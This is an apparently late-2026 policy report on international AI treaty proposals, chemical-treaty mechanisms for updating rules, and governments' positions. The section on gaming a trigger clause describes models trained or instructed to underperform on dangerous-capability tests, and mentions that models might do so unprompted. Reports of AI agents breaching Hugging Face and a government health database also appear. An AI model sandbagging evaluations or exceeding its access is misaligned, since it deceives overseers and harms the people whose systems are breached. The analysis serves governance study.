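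UN officials have continued to support the idea. In September, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, asked for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In late November, Secretary-General Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). In practice, that moves the target to the end of 2027.

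### New proposals in 2026

The most prominent proposals of 2026 were not draft treaties. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported in September that Guterres wanted states to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Such a framework would not have to be a treaty. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) described a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents, rather than limits on what either country may build.

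Some lawmakers began with national bans. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) described bills in the United States and Britain. The American bill would also make it national policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. In the same month, Miotti (2026) argued in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should not wait for another warning before acting.

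What these bans would prohibit depends on how they define "superintelligence". Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The American bill from Senator Sanders and Congressman Casar includes any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models on sale in 2026 might already qualify, depending on how a court read "a broad range". Two countries could both ban superintelligence but, using these different definitions, ban very different things.

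OpenAI also wants limits, but it proposed an agreement between companies rather than governments. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 1 December that the company had asked its rivals to cap how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold, and the limits could loosen as confidence in safety grew. The proposal resembles the conditional treaty and would need reliable tests just as much. It would also need a way to measure how far a system surpasses people.

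### Framework conventions and international agencies

Some researchers would put off the hardest questions by starting with a framework convention. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, two scholars of AI law, recommend this approach because separate treaties on each AI problem could leave a confusing patchwork. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others proposed such a convention in 2024, with nine possible protocols on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and making decisions about it fairly. Under their proposal, only a joint international laboratory could build systems above a "tolerable" level of risk, and states would prohibit systems with an "unacceptable" risk until adequate safeguards existed.

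States could sign such a convention without agreeing on what "tolerable" means, which makes it the easiest of these proposals to accept. But they might never agree, as the climate convention's vague aim showed. Villalobos and Maas would have the convention name its protocols, set dates for negotiating them, and offer members economic benefits such as access to markets. Other researchers doubt that any treaty is feasible soon and would rather strengthen the existing mix of summits, standards bodies and voluntary commitments.

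Several proposals include an international agency. Ho and colleagues described one that would set safety standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. They likened it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and account for the material there, and to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which agrees standards for air travel and audits how well governments enforce them.

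An AI agency on the nuclear model would need something physical to count, in practice chips, so it would work only if computing power were a good guide to danger. An agency on the aviation model would depend on experts knowing which safety practices work. Trager and others prefer the aviation model. Their agency would certify countries whose rules met international standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with the rest, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

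The main difficulties Ho and colleagues saw were that AI could change too fast for the standards and that states might have little reason to take part. They thought monitoring between major rivals would be very hard, but that these rivals might still share an interest in safety. The UN High-level Advisory Body was also cautious. In its 2024 report, it recommended a small AI office within the UN secretariat but left open whether to create an international AI agency.

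States could create an AI agency before agreeing on the strongest rules. A UN conference approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, but the IAEA received much of its present role later, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. An AI agency could likewise begin with testing and advice, then take on enforcement if governments agreed on limits.

### Four questions behind the proposals

Most of these proposals depend on the same four questions: how likely severe harm is, whether danger rises with computation, whether tests can measure dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards work. The proposals need different answers, so a finding that supports one treaty can undermine another. Suppose the UN panel concluded that tests for dangerous abilities were unreliable. The conditional treaty would lose its factual basis, since the institutes could not tell which models to pause. The case for a halt would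 become stronger, because one argument for it is that nobody can detect the danger in advance. A government that already doubted the danger might see no reason to sign either treaty.

Better tests would make audits more attractive and a general halt harder to justify. A government that wants a particular treaty therefore has a reason to welcome some findings and resist others, even if it does not dispute the science.

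Each question also has a part that scientists cannot answer. The last two rows of the table show what a panel could examine and what governments would have to decide.

| | How likely is severe harm? | Does computation track danger? | Can tests measure dangerous abilities? | Do safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Existing harms are reason enough | Not used | Useful for assessing risks | Each state judges |
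| Compute cap (2023) | Likely enough for a ban | Essential | Useful for revising the cap | Proof needed to lift the ban |
| Conditional treaty (2025) | Likely enough to justify checks | Needed as a first filter | Essential | Essential |
| Halt before superintelligence (2025) | Even 10 percent is too much | Essential | Assumes not, before training | Assumes not yet |
| Red lines (2025) | Serious enough for each banned item | Not used | Essential for limits on abilities | Developers may have to prove it |
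| UN framework convention | Left mostly to protocols | Left to protocols | Left to protocols | Left to protocols |
| **What a panel could examine** | Evidence and the range of forecasts, but no firm figure | How closely, and how fast this changes | How often tests miss or exaggerate an ability | How often known safeguards fail |
| **What governments must choose** | How much risk to accept | Where to set the limit | Which abilities to restrict | How much proof to demand, and from whom |

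## How scientific findings can be written into treaty obligations

Any treaty limit on AI would need regular revision because the science behind it would keep changing. If each revision needed new ratifications, the limit could be years out of date before it applied. Governments faced the same problem when they wrote treaties on chemicals, and they linked their rules to scientific advice in several ways. The weakest links leave states free to ignore the advice, and the strongest can bind a state that voted against a change.

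### Citing findings in a preamble

A treaty opens with a preamble, where governments explain why they are acting. In the preamble to the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), governments recognised that emissions of certain substances can significantly deplete the ozone layer and that measures to protect it "should be based on relevant scientific knowledge".

Scientific findings stated in a treaty's preamble create no duties themselves, but courts and governments can use them to interpret the articles that follow. A state that has signed the treaty will also find it awkward to dispute the findings later. Negotiators settle the preamble's wording along with the rest of the treaty, so a state that dislikes a sentence can hold out for a weaker one or refuse to join.

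Findings written into a treaty's preamble stay the same unless the parties amend the treaty. This is a serious weakness for a treaty on AI. A preamble based on the UN panel's July 2026 report would have left out the Hugging Face breach, which became public two weeks later.

### An advisory board on chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a permanent board of scientists. According to the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page, its 25 members serve in a personal capacity for up to two consecutive three-year terms. They report to the Director-General, who sends their reports, with a response, to a council of member governments.

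The board cannot change a rule, so a government that dislikes its advice can ignore it. But the convention guarantees that governments will discuss the science. Every five years the parties hold a special session to review how the treaty is working, and they are supposed to take scientific and technological developments into account, as The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC* explains. The board writes a longer report for each session.

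Several members work for military research bodies, including those of Sweden, India and the US Army. An AI treaty could set up its own advisory body with similar military expertise and let it examine military systems, which the UN panel cannot do.

For narrower questions, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group with outside experts. These groups often have two years, according to Hotchkiss and Clapham. One on AI started work on 1 January 2025 on the board's recommendation (OPCW, 2025), and its report is dated 3 March 2026 (OPCW, *Scientific Advisory Board* document list). At the doubling times the UN panel reported, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would have grown 4- to 11-fold in those 14 months.

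### Compulsory reviews of the ozone rules

A review clause requires governments to review the evidence on a schedule. The Montreal Protocol has one, reproduced on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6* page. Since 1990, the parties have had to assess their controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they convene expert panels and decide their membership and what they should study. The panels then have a year to report.

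The parties must hold the review, but they don't have to change anything afterwards. A state that dislikes the panels' findings can oppose any new rule based on them. The clause still helps governments that want tighter controls, because they never have to win a vote to reopen the subject.

Four years between reviews would be far too long for AI. A treaty could require a review every year and name the UN panel's annual report as part of the evidence, without changing the panel's mandate.

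### A committee that recommends chemicals for control

The *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2001) restricts chemicals that last for years in the environment, build up in living things and travel long distances. The restrictions apply to the chemicals listed in its annexes, and governments can add to the lists as follows:

1. A party proposes a chemical, and the secretariat checks that the proposal contains the required information.
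2. A review committee tests the proposal against criteria in the treaty.
3. If the chemical meets them, the committee collects comments from all parties and writes a risk profile. It then decides whether the likely harm is serious enough that "global action is warranted".
4. If it is, the committee studies possible controls and recommends whether to list the chemical.
5. The Conference of the Parties, where all the member governments meet, makes the decision.

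Governments designate the committee's experts, and the conference appoints them, balancing representation across regions. The committee tries to reach consensus, but if it can't, it can make a recommendation by a two-thirds vote. One way to address the evidence dilemma is the convention's rule that a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from going ahead.

The committee cannot bind the conference. Governments listed PFHxS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, "taking note" of the committee's recommendation, according to the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024). The conference can also revive a proposal that the committee has twice set aside. It needs a three-quarters majority to list a chemical if it cannot reach consensus.

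The committee has no overall deadline. After it makes a recommendation, at least 18 months pass before a listing takes effect, because governments must have six months' notice of the proposed text and the listing must then wait a year after the UN formally notifies them of it.

During that year, a state can opt out in writing. It can also declare when it joins that no new listing will apply to it until it ratifies that listing separately. These options can delay a listing for years. The listing of endosulfan, a pesticide, took effect for Canada on 1 August 2022, more than 11 years after the conference agreed to it (Government of Canada, 2022).

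The list has kept growing despite these loopholes. In 2025 the conference added the insecticide chlorpyrifos and two groups of industrial chemicals, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Text of the Convention* page.

### Adjustments that bind every party

Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol provides a stronger mechanism. The parties can vote, based on the expert panels' assessments, to cut production or use of a listed chemical further or faster. The cut binds all parties without ratification, including those that voted against it. A state that cannot accept the cut can only leave the protocol.

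Proposals must reach the parties at least six months before the meeting. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they need a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the UN sends formal notice.

In practice, adjustments to the Montreal Protocol have taken effect about eight months after the parties agreed them. The parties agreed the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) on 29 June 1990, and the changes took effect on 7 March 1991. Changes agreed in December 1995 applied from August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Including the notice period, the process takes about 14 months from proposal to effect.

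The parties made adjustments at seven of their meetings between 1990 and 2018. For example, they moved the deadline for ending production of the main CFCs from 2000 to 1996.

States could accept this procedure partly because it covers only chemicals already in the protocol, so a government that ratified had some idea of what later votes could require of it. The parties can add a new chemical only by amending the protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

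The voting rule originally required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. A 1990 amendment, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, replaced this requirement with separate majorities of developing and other countries. If an AI treaty copied the original rule but used computing power instead of consumption, the United States, which has most of the known AI supercomputing capacity, could block every adjustment alone. Under the 1990 rule, it could be outvoted, and that risk might keep it from joining.

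The table compares the five devices.

| Device | Who decides | Majority | Time for a change | How a state can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Negotiators | Same as for the whole treaty | Fixed unless the parties amend it | Resist the wording or stay out |
| Advisory board (chemical weapons) | Governments, after hearing advice | No vote on the advice | 14 months for the study of AI | Ignore the advice |
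| Review (ozone) | The parties | No vote needed to hold it | At least one review every four years | Oppose any new rule |
| Listing (pollutants) | The conference, advised by a committee | Consensus, or three quarters | At least 18 months after the committee's work | Opt out |
| Adjustment (ozone) | The parties, advised by panels | Consensus, or two thirds with both groups in favour | At least a year, in practice about 14 months | Leave the protocol |

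### An illustrative AI clause

Governments could also write a trigger clause, under which a scientific finding brings a duty into effect without another vote. The clause below is an invented illustration and does not come from any proposal:

*Each party shall require the safeguards in Annex B for any AI model that reaches the level set in Annex A on the agreed evaluation.*

Suppose Annex A names the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The agreed evaluation is a set of 200 secret break-in tasks, and a model reaches the level by completing 30 percent of them. Annex B might then require strong security against theft of the model, limits on who can use it, and outside inspections. The parties would have voted on all of this in advance, so these requirements would apply as soon as a model reached the level.

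The scientists would have to certify that the tasks resembled real break-ins, that the model had not seen the tasks in training, and that the testers had drawn out its best performance. They would also have to state the margin of error, but they would not certify that the model was dangerous or safe.

Certifying that testers had seen a model's best performance would be hard. Scholefield and colleagues report that some developers claim to get better results from their own models than outsiders can, but under this clause a developer would want a low score, so independent testers would need the developer's tools and deep access to the model. One proposal that Scholefield and colleagues describe would have private auditors run routine tests through the ordinary user interface, while public bodies with security clearances would run tests that require access to a model's inner workings.

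Because test scores have a margin of error, the effective limit in a treaty depends on who bears the burden of proof. With 200 tasks and the usual 95 percent level of confidence, a score near 30 percent could be off by about six points either way. If developers had to show that a model's true success rate was below 30 percent, any score above about 24 percent would trigger the safeguards. If testers had to show that the true rate was above 30 percent, a model would have to score about 37 percent to trigger them. The two rules would put the effective limit about 13 points apart, even though the number in the treaty stayed the same.

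Governments would have to choose the threshold score and the burden of proof, because both depend on how much risk they accept. Scientists could help by describing what models that scored 20, 30 or 40 percent on the test did outside it. Safety institutes could set the threshold score more quickly, as they would set the compute threshold in Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty, but technical experts would then be deciding how much risk the public should bear.

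Changing the level through the ozone procedure would take about 14 months. Governments could save time by letting a scientific committee replace individual tasks when needed, for example after a leak. They could also let the committee lower the level for six months by a two-thirds vote, with the change lapsing unless the parties confirmed it. Adding a new ability to Annex A would be a bigger step, like adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol, and many states would want to ratify it first.

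The treaty would also have to settle whether a state could refuse a change to the level. If states could opt out, as they can under the Stockholm Convention, a government could exempt itself from a lower level just as one of its companies was about to reach it. If they could not, the leading AI countries would probably insist on a veto over the level.

### How a company or a state could game the test

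A company facing this clause would want its model to score lower. If it obtained the secret tasks, it could train the model to fail them. Even without them, it could instruct the model to do badly whenever it detected a test of dangerous abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that models might also do this without being instructed to.

A company could also submit a weak version of its model and improve it after the test, or keep its best model for internal use and never submit it. The treaty could close these gaps by covering internal models and requiring a new test after any major change. Dividing a break-in among several models that each scored below the level would be harder to catch. Testers would have to evaluate the models working together, but the UN panel considers the methods for testing AI agents underdeveloped.

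If all the safeguards applied from 30 percent, even an honest company would have a reason to stop at 29. Governments could weaken this incentive by applying some safeguards from 15 percent and the rest from 30.

A government could protect its own companies by delaying a certificate, appointing lenient testers or classifying a model as military. It could also press for a test on which a rival's models would score high and its own would not. The treaty could counter delay by applying the safeguards automatically if testers had not certified a result within, say, 60 days. The military loophole would be harder to close, because states would have to accept inspections of systems they wanted to keep secret.

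### Why the UN panel could not run the test

The UN panel could not do this job under its present mandate, which limits it to existing research on non-military AI. Applying the clause would require new tests, and the panel has no right to examine a company's models. The panel's reports must also be non-prescriptive, which would be hard to reconcile with a certificate that automatically imposed safeguards.

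The UN General Assembly could broaden the panel's mandate, but its resolutions could not make companies open their models to testers or make governments act on the results. States would have to accept those duties in a treaty. The treaty would also have to set up a technical body or assign the work to existing ones, such as national AI safety institutes.

Ho and colleagues also proposed separate bodies for scientific assessment and standard-setting. Because international standard-setting is slow, they suggested that the standards body work with faster expert groups. For urgent risks, they thought a small group of leading AI states might have to act first.

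A body with legal powers would probably meet more resistance than the panel has. The panel had no authority over AI policy, but when the Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, the American representative still said that "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, Inquirer Plus reported.

### Whether legal force would politicise the science

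If a valuable product can be held back for scoring 37 percent but not 36 percent, companies and governments will try to influence who does the testing and how. Scientists may also become more cautious about reporting dangers. A committee that knew its finding would cost a company billions might demand stronger evidence than it would for an ordinary report, and so identify some dangers later than it should.

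Scientific assessments of AI are especially exposed to this pressure. Ho and colleagues wanted a clear buffer between experts and policymakers, but pointed out that AI lacks the established scientific discipline that helps protect the IPCC from political interests. Tucker and colleagues already question how the UN panel secures its independence, even though its findings are not binding. A body whose findings were binding would face more pressure.

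The usual reply is that scientists can judge the evidence and leave the decision to governments. The ozone treaty began this way. Under 1989 terms of reference published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a panel of atmospheric scientists wrote a report on the science. A working group of governments then combined it with three other reports and drafted the recommendations, so the scientists did not have to propose a cut in ozone-depleting chemicals.

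In practice, the roles of experts and governments overlap. The Stockholm Convention's experts must decide whether "global action is warranted", which depends partly on how much harm people should tolerate. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments can vote on scientific estimates of how strongly each chemical depletes ozone. The protocol has still worked well, so the two roles do not have to be perfectly separate. Governments must base their adjustments on the expert panels' assessments, which makes departures from the science easier to notice.

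Under a trigger clause, governments first choose a capability level, and scientists later measure whether models have reached it. If the level is well above what any current model can do, no government knows whose company will reach it first, so all of them have some reason to choose a sensible level. This advantage disappears if one company's model is already at 28 percent when the talks begin, because everyone will know which company the clause will affect first.

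Governments could still pressure the testers after setting the level. The treaty could require two teams from rival countries to test each model separately and publish their scores and methods, but not the secret tasks. A government that wanted a false result would then have to influence both teams or explain why its own team's score was so different from the other's.

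## Where governments stand on a binding agreement

Governments must agree to negotiate a treaty before any model can be tested under one. By early December 2026, the UN General Assembly had not given anyone a mandate for treaty talks, although governments were discussing AI more than they used to. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the Assembly's main debate that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

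### The Security Council hears the case for control

On 23 September, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which held the presidency that month, called the meeting. To justify bringing AI to a body that deals with threats to peace, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that they could use to do harm.

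The heads of three AI companies spoke to the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had breached that summer, joined by video. Yoshua Bengio warned of a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

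Unlike the General Assembly, the Security Council can impose legal duties on every UN member without a treaty. In 2004 it required all states to pass laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could in theory do something similar for AI, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution. The September meeting was only a briefing, and the two countries with most of the computing power responded very differently to the companies' appeal.

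### The United States: dialogue but no global governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about losing control of AI did not justify halting progress or creating new international bodies to limit it. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had told the General Assembly much the same the day before. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quoted Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" and pointed out that even China's leader, Xi Jinping, took a different position. The United States had already objected to the UN's authority in February, when it voted against the panel's members.

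The administration had given its economic reasons in June. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). He also argued that countries should not try to build every part of the technology themselves. He wanted them to partner with other free-market economies and contribute to the next breakthroughs, an approach he called "innovation sovereignty".

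Helberg was speaking at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Brookings counts 24 signatories to the group's non-binding declaration, including the European Union. At the June summit, the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. Kratsios also told allies and partners in New York that the United States wanted them to share in the technology's benefits.

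At home, the administration treats some models as a security matter. An executive order of 2 June set up a classified process for identifying the most advanced ones. Their developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Brookings notes that the order doesn't explain what officials should do with this access beyond deciding whether a model belongs in the category. Still, the government would have little reason to ask for early access if it saw no danger in these models, unless it mainly wanted to use them itself.

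### China: UN oversight and an organisation in Shanghai

China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that every country should be free to choose the AI technology it wants. He criticised countries that form cliques and force others to take sides, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". He also urged governments to promote open-source models, the approach China favours.

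China is also building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders later that year. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to innovate together, which is closer to a development agency than an inspectorate. It is unclear whether it would have any power over a company training a dangerous model.

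China's support for a UN process and for open models suits a country in second place. A UN process would give the United States one vote among 193, and open models weaken the hold of American companies that keep theirs closed. But the two positions could conflict. The UN panel found that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse of a model once anyone can download it, so a strict safety treaty might restrict the very models that China wants other countries to adopt. Until somebody proposes such a restriction, China can support oversight in general without giving up much.

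### Europe and the 22 states for human control

The European Union relied on the UN panel more explicitly than any other major party. In Geneva in July, its representative, Roberto Viola, said that the political debate on AI was outpacing the evidence, and that governments were making decisions, or avoiding them, based on projections, advocacy and competitive pressure. The panel would supply a "factual baseline" for policy, which was also why the EU thought it had to be free of outside influence.

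Viola said that only rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent and internationally validated evidence gives policymakers a solid basis. The panel's first report would have trouble meeting that standard because the panel has not described any outside review. A government that disliked a later finding could cite the EU's standard to dispute it.

The EU wanted a shared commitment that AI should serve everyone and offered its experience with its own AI law, but it did not ask for a treaty. But this summer it postponed that law's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, although rules on transparency took effect in August.

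Individual European governments went further in September. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI to the atom and told the Security Council that the international community must now regulate AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said that AI companies were admitting they could not be left to prevent disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". Britain will lead the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. Miliband promised to put the control of AI at the centre of the group's discussions and to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it cannot make law and its communiqués are not binding.

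On 21 September, the day the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' calls that week but said that practical solutions were needed. Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He said each country should immediately adopt measures such as licensing, liability for companies and executives, and a halt to AI systems that improve themselves. He also said countries should shut out of their markets any company that could not meet basic safety requirements.

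Aguirre's criticism is fair. Hardly any government would publicly say it wants AI to escape human control, so declaring the principle doesn't show which governments would accept limits. Only twenty-two countries, about a ninth of the UN's members, have put their names to the declaration. But they have agreed on an outcome they all want to avoid, and Sarewitz thought science could begin to help at that point.

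### Developing countries: capacity first

The Group of 77 and China regards AI as "first and foremost, a development issue". Speaking for the bloc in Geneva, Uruguay said the panel's report confirmed, with scientific evidence, many concerns that developing countries had raised all along. Uruguay highlighted the findings that computing power, data, models and expertise are concentrated in a few places, and that AI could deepen existing inequalities unless countries invest in infrastructure and skills.

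The bloc asked for permanent programmes to build up universities, regulators and research centres, and for voluntary funds to pay for them. It also wanted the Global Dialogue to connect countries with UN experts and partners who could help. It would judge the Dialogue by whether more developing countries gained access to knowledge, infrastructure, finance and technology.

In its statement, the Group of 77 called the UN the most legitimate and inclusive forum for cooperation on AI. It also endorsed human oversight and safe AI, but insisted on respect for national sovereignty and "policy space", meaning a government's freedom to choose its own policies. A binding treaty would reduce that freedom for every government that joined. The group did not mention a treaty or the panel's findings on loss of control.

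China's place in the bloc is a little awkward because it joined a complaint about the concentration of AI while holding the second-largest share of known supercomputing power. It has good reason to stand with poorer countries against American dominance, but some of their demands, if fully met, would apply to China as well.

Liberia is one developing country that does not put safety second. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned during the September meetings against letting "the cost of today's hesitation" become a catastrophe. Liberia has no AI industry to protect and few defenses against a system built elsewhere, so it has a lot to gain from rules that bind other countries.

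### What the Geneva Dialogue agreed and left open

All these governments could give their views at the first Global Dialogue in July. The organisers had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, according to Brookings. Most of the other groups, which included companies, researchers and civil society, put safety first.

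The United States' representative, White House adviser Katie Strickland, talked about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that AI might develop "faster than any of us realize" and that international cooperation was essential, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Secretary-General Guterres said a future agreement would have to be "worthy of global trust" and put safety first, especially for children, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). He did not say whether it should be binding.

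The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary on 8 September. They wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". According to CADE, they saw views converging on narrowing the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, building skills and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and cooperating across borders.

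Protecting children stood out among these themes, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). In June, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, had also called for a safer digital space for minors. Governments can agree on this fairly easily because protecting children does little to weaken any country's military or economic position.

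The co-chairs wrote in their summary that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). In other words, governments had not agreed on what international rules should cover, which problems should come first, or which organisation should be in charge. They would have to settle all three before starting on the details of a treaty.

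The most tangible results in Geneva were an improved online catalogue of UN agencies' AI projects and, within it, a new page of training and fellowships for governments. A UNESCO official said the agencies had 623 initiatives between them, only 87 of which involved more than one agency. This work is useful and close to what the Group of 77 had asked for, but it doesn't restrain anyone.

Delegations used the panel's report selectively. The Group of 77 drew on its findings on concentration and inequality. The EU praised the panel as a source of evidence but did not cite a particular finding. At a private discussion that Brookings held two weeks later, some participants thought the report had moved the UN's debate beyond capacity-building into safety and security. Others found the discussion in Geneva abstract. Both views could be right, since a report can widen what diplomats discuss without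 changing what they are prepared to sign.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, come from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They have the harder job of getting governments to agree on priorities. This may be the last Dialogue, because the Assembly has so far authorised no session after it.

### The vote on Russia's draft resolution

A vote in late November indicated how difficult it would be to reach an agreement. The General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and development matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which drew on a UN press release, the text affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development. It also addresses support for the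 panel and the Global Dialogue.

According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, described it as a simple text about "technology for all". He told RIA Novosti that its supporters were states that wanted to build their digital future without dictation from a few countries and corporations.

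Most of the recorded objections were to how Russia had gone about it:

- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- Britain pointed to the vote itself as proof that the text lacked consensus.
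- The United States objected to the content, saying the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.

Some governments that did not oppose the draft also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but asked for respect for the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

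The 57 votes against the draft do not show opposition to controls on AI. Norway voted against it two months after helping lead the declaration on human control. The EU still supports the panel, but in November it opposed a text that addressed support for it. The draft's sponsor probably influenced the vote too, since many of these governments support Ukraine in its war with Russia.

The 79 votes in favour do not show a majority for a treaty either, because the draft contains no call for countries to limit their AI. Even if every supporter wanted a treaty, they would fall short of the two-thirds majority that a treaty conference usually needs. Abstentions don't count, so that majority would be 91 of the 136 votes cast.

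The draft goes to the full General Assembly in December. The same 193 states sit in both bodies, so the result will probably be similar. The resolution, if adopted, will be non-binding, like the Assembly's earlier ones on AI. The greater damage may be to the habit of consensus. States created the panel without a vote in August 2025, but fifteen months later they could not agree on a text that mostly repeated what they had already established.

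### A channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for dealing with incidents. The Center on International Cooperation noted that the deal is narrow.

Such a channel would be useful to two rivals if, for example, an AI agent under test at an American company escaped and broke into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. If their American counterparts could tell them that it was an accident, and how to stop the agent, both sides would be less likely to do something they regretted. The channel would be worth having even if the two governments disagreed about how dangerous AI is in general. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for much the same reason, while they were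 still building weapons against each other.

The American side must also be willing to admit that an American system caused the trouble, and the Chinese side must be willing to believe it. Even Australia, a close US ally, learned of the breach of its health data only months later. Governments can share only what they know through a channel between them, and companies may be slow to tell them.

The deal also helps to explain the American position. By agreeing to a channel for reporting AI accidents, the administration seems to accept that they are a real risk and that some dangers cross borders. It also seems to prefer dealing with those dangers directly with the one country that matters most, rather than sharing authority with 191 others. That preference makes a treaty negotiated at the UN less likely, but is less of an obstacle to one that starts with two parties.

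### Autonomous weapons: talks without a treaty

Governments have spent much longer discussing one military use of AI: autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. These talks have run since 2014 under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons. Decisions require consensus, as they did in the 1996 landmine talks in the same forum.

Support for a treaty on autonomous weapons is broad. In 2023 Guterres and the head of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to agree on one by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations. At the UN in September 2026, Guterres warned again of "killer robots", and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said there was already a real possibility that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield. Aguirre's institute reported that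 ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York had called for negotiations to begin in November, when the parties to the 1980 convention would hold their review conference.

The November talks ended without a commitment to binding rules. Russia, Belarus and North Korea cast the three votes against the 2024 resolution. In November 2026, all three sponsored the Second Committee's AI draft, which leaves out military uses. Russia is fighting a war in which both sides depend on drones, so it would give up something of immediate value under a ban. The United States is also avoiding a commitment. In June, President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and an end to contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products.

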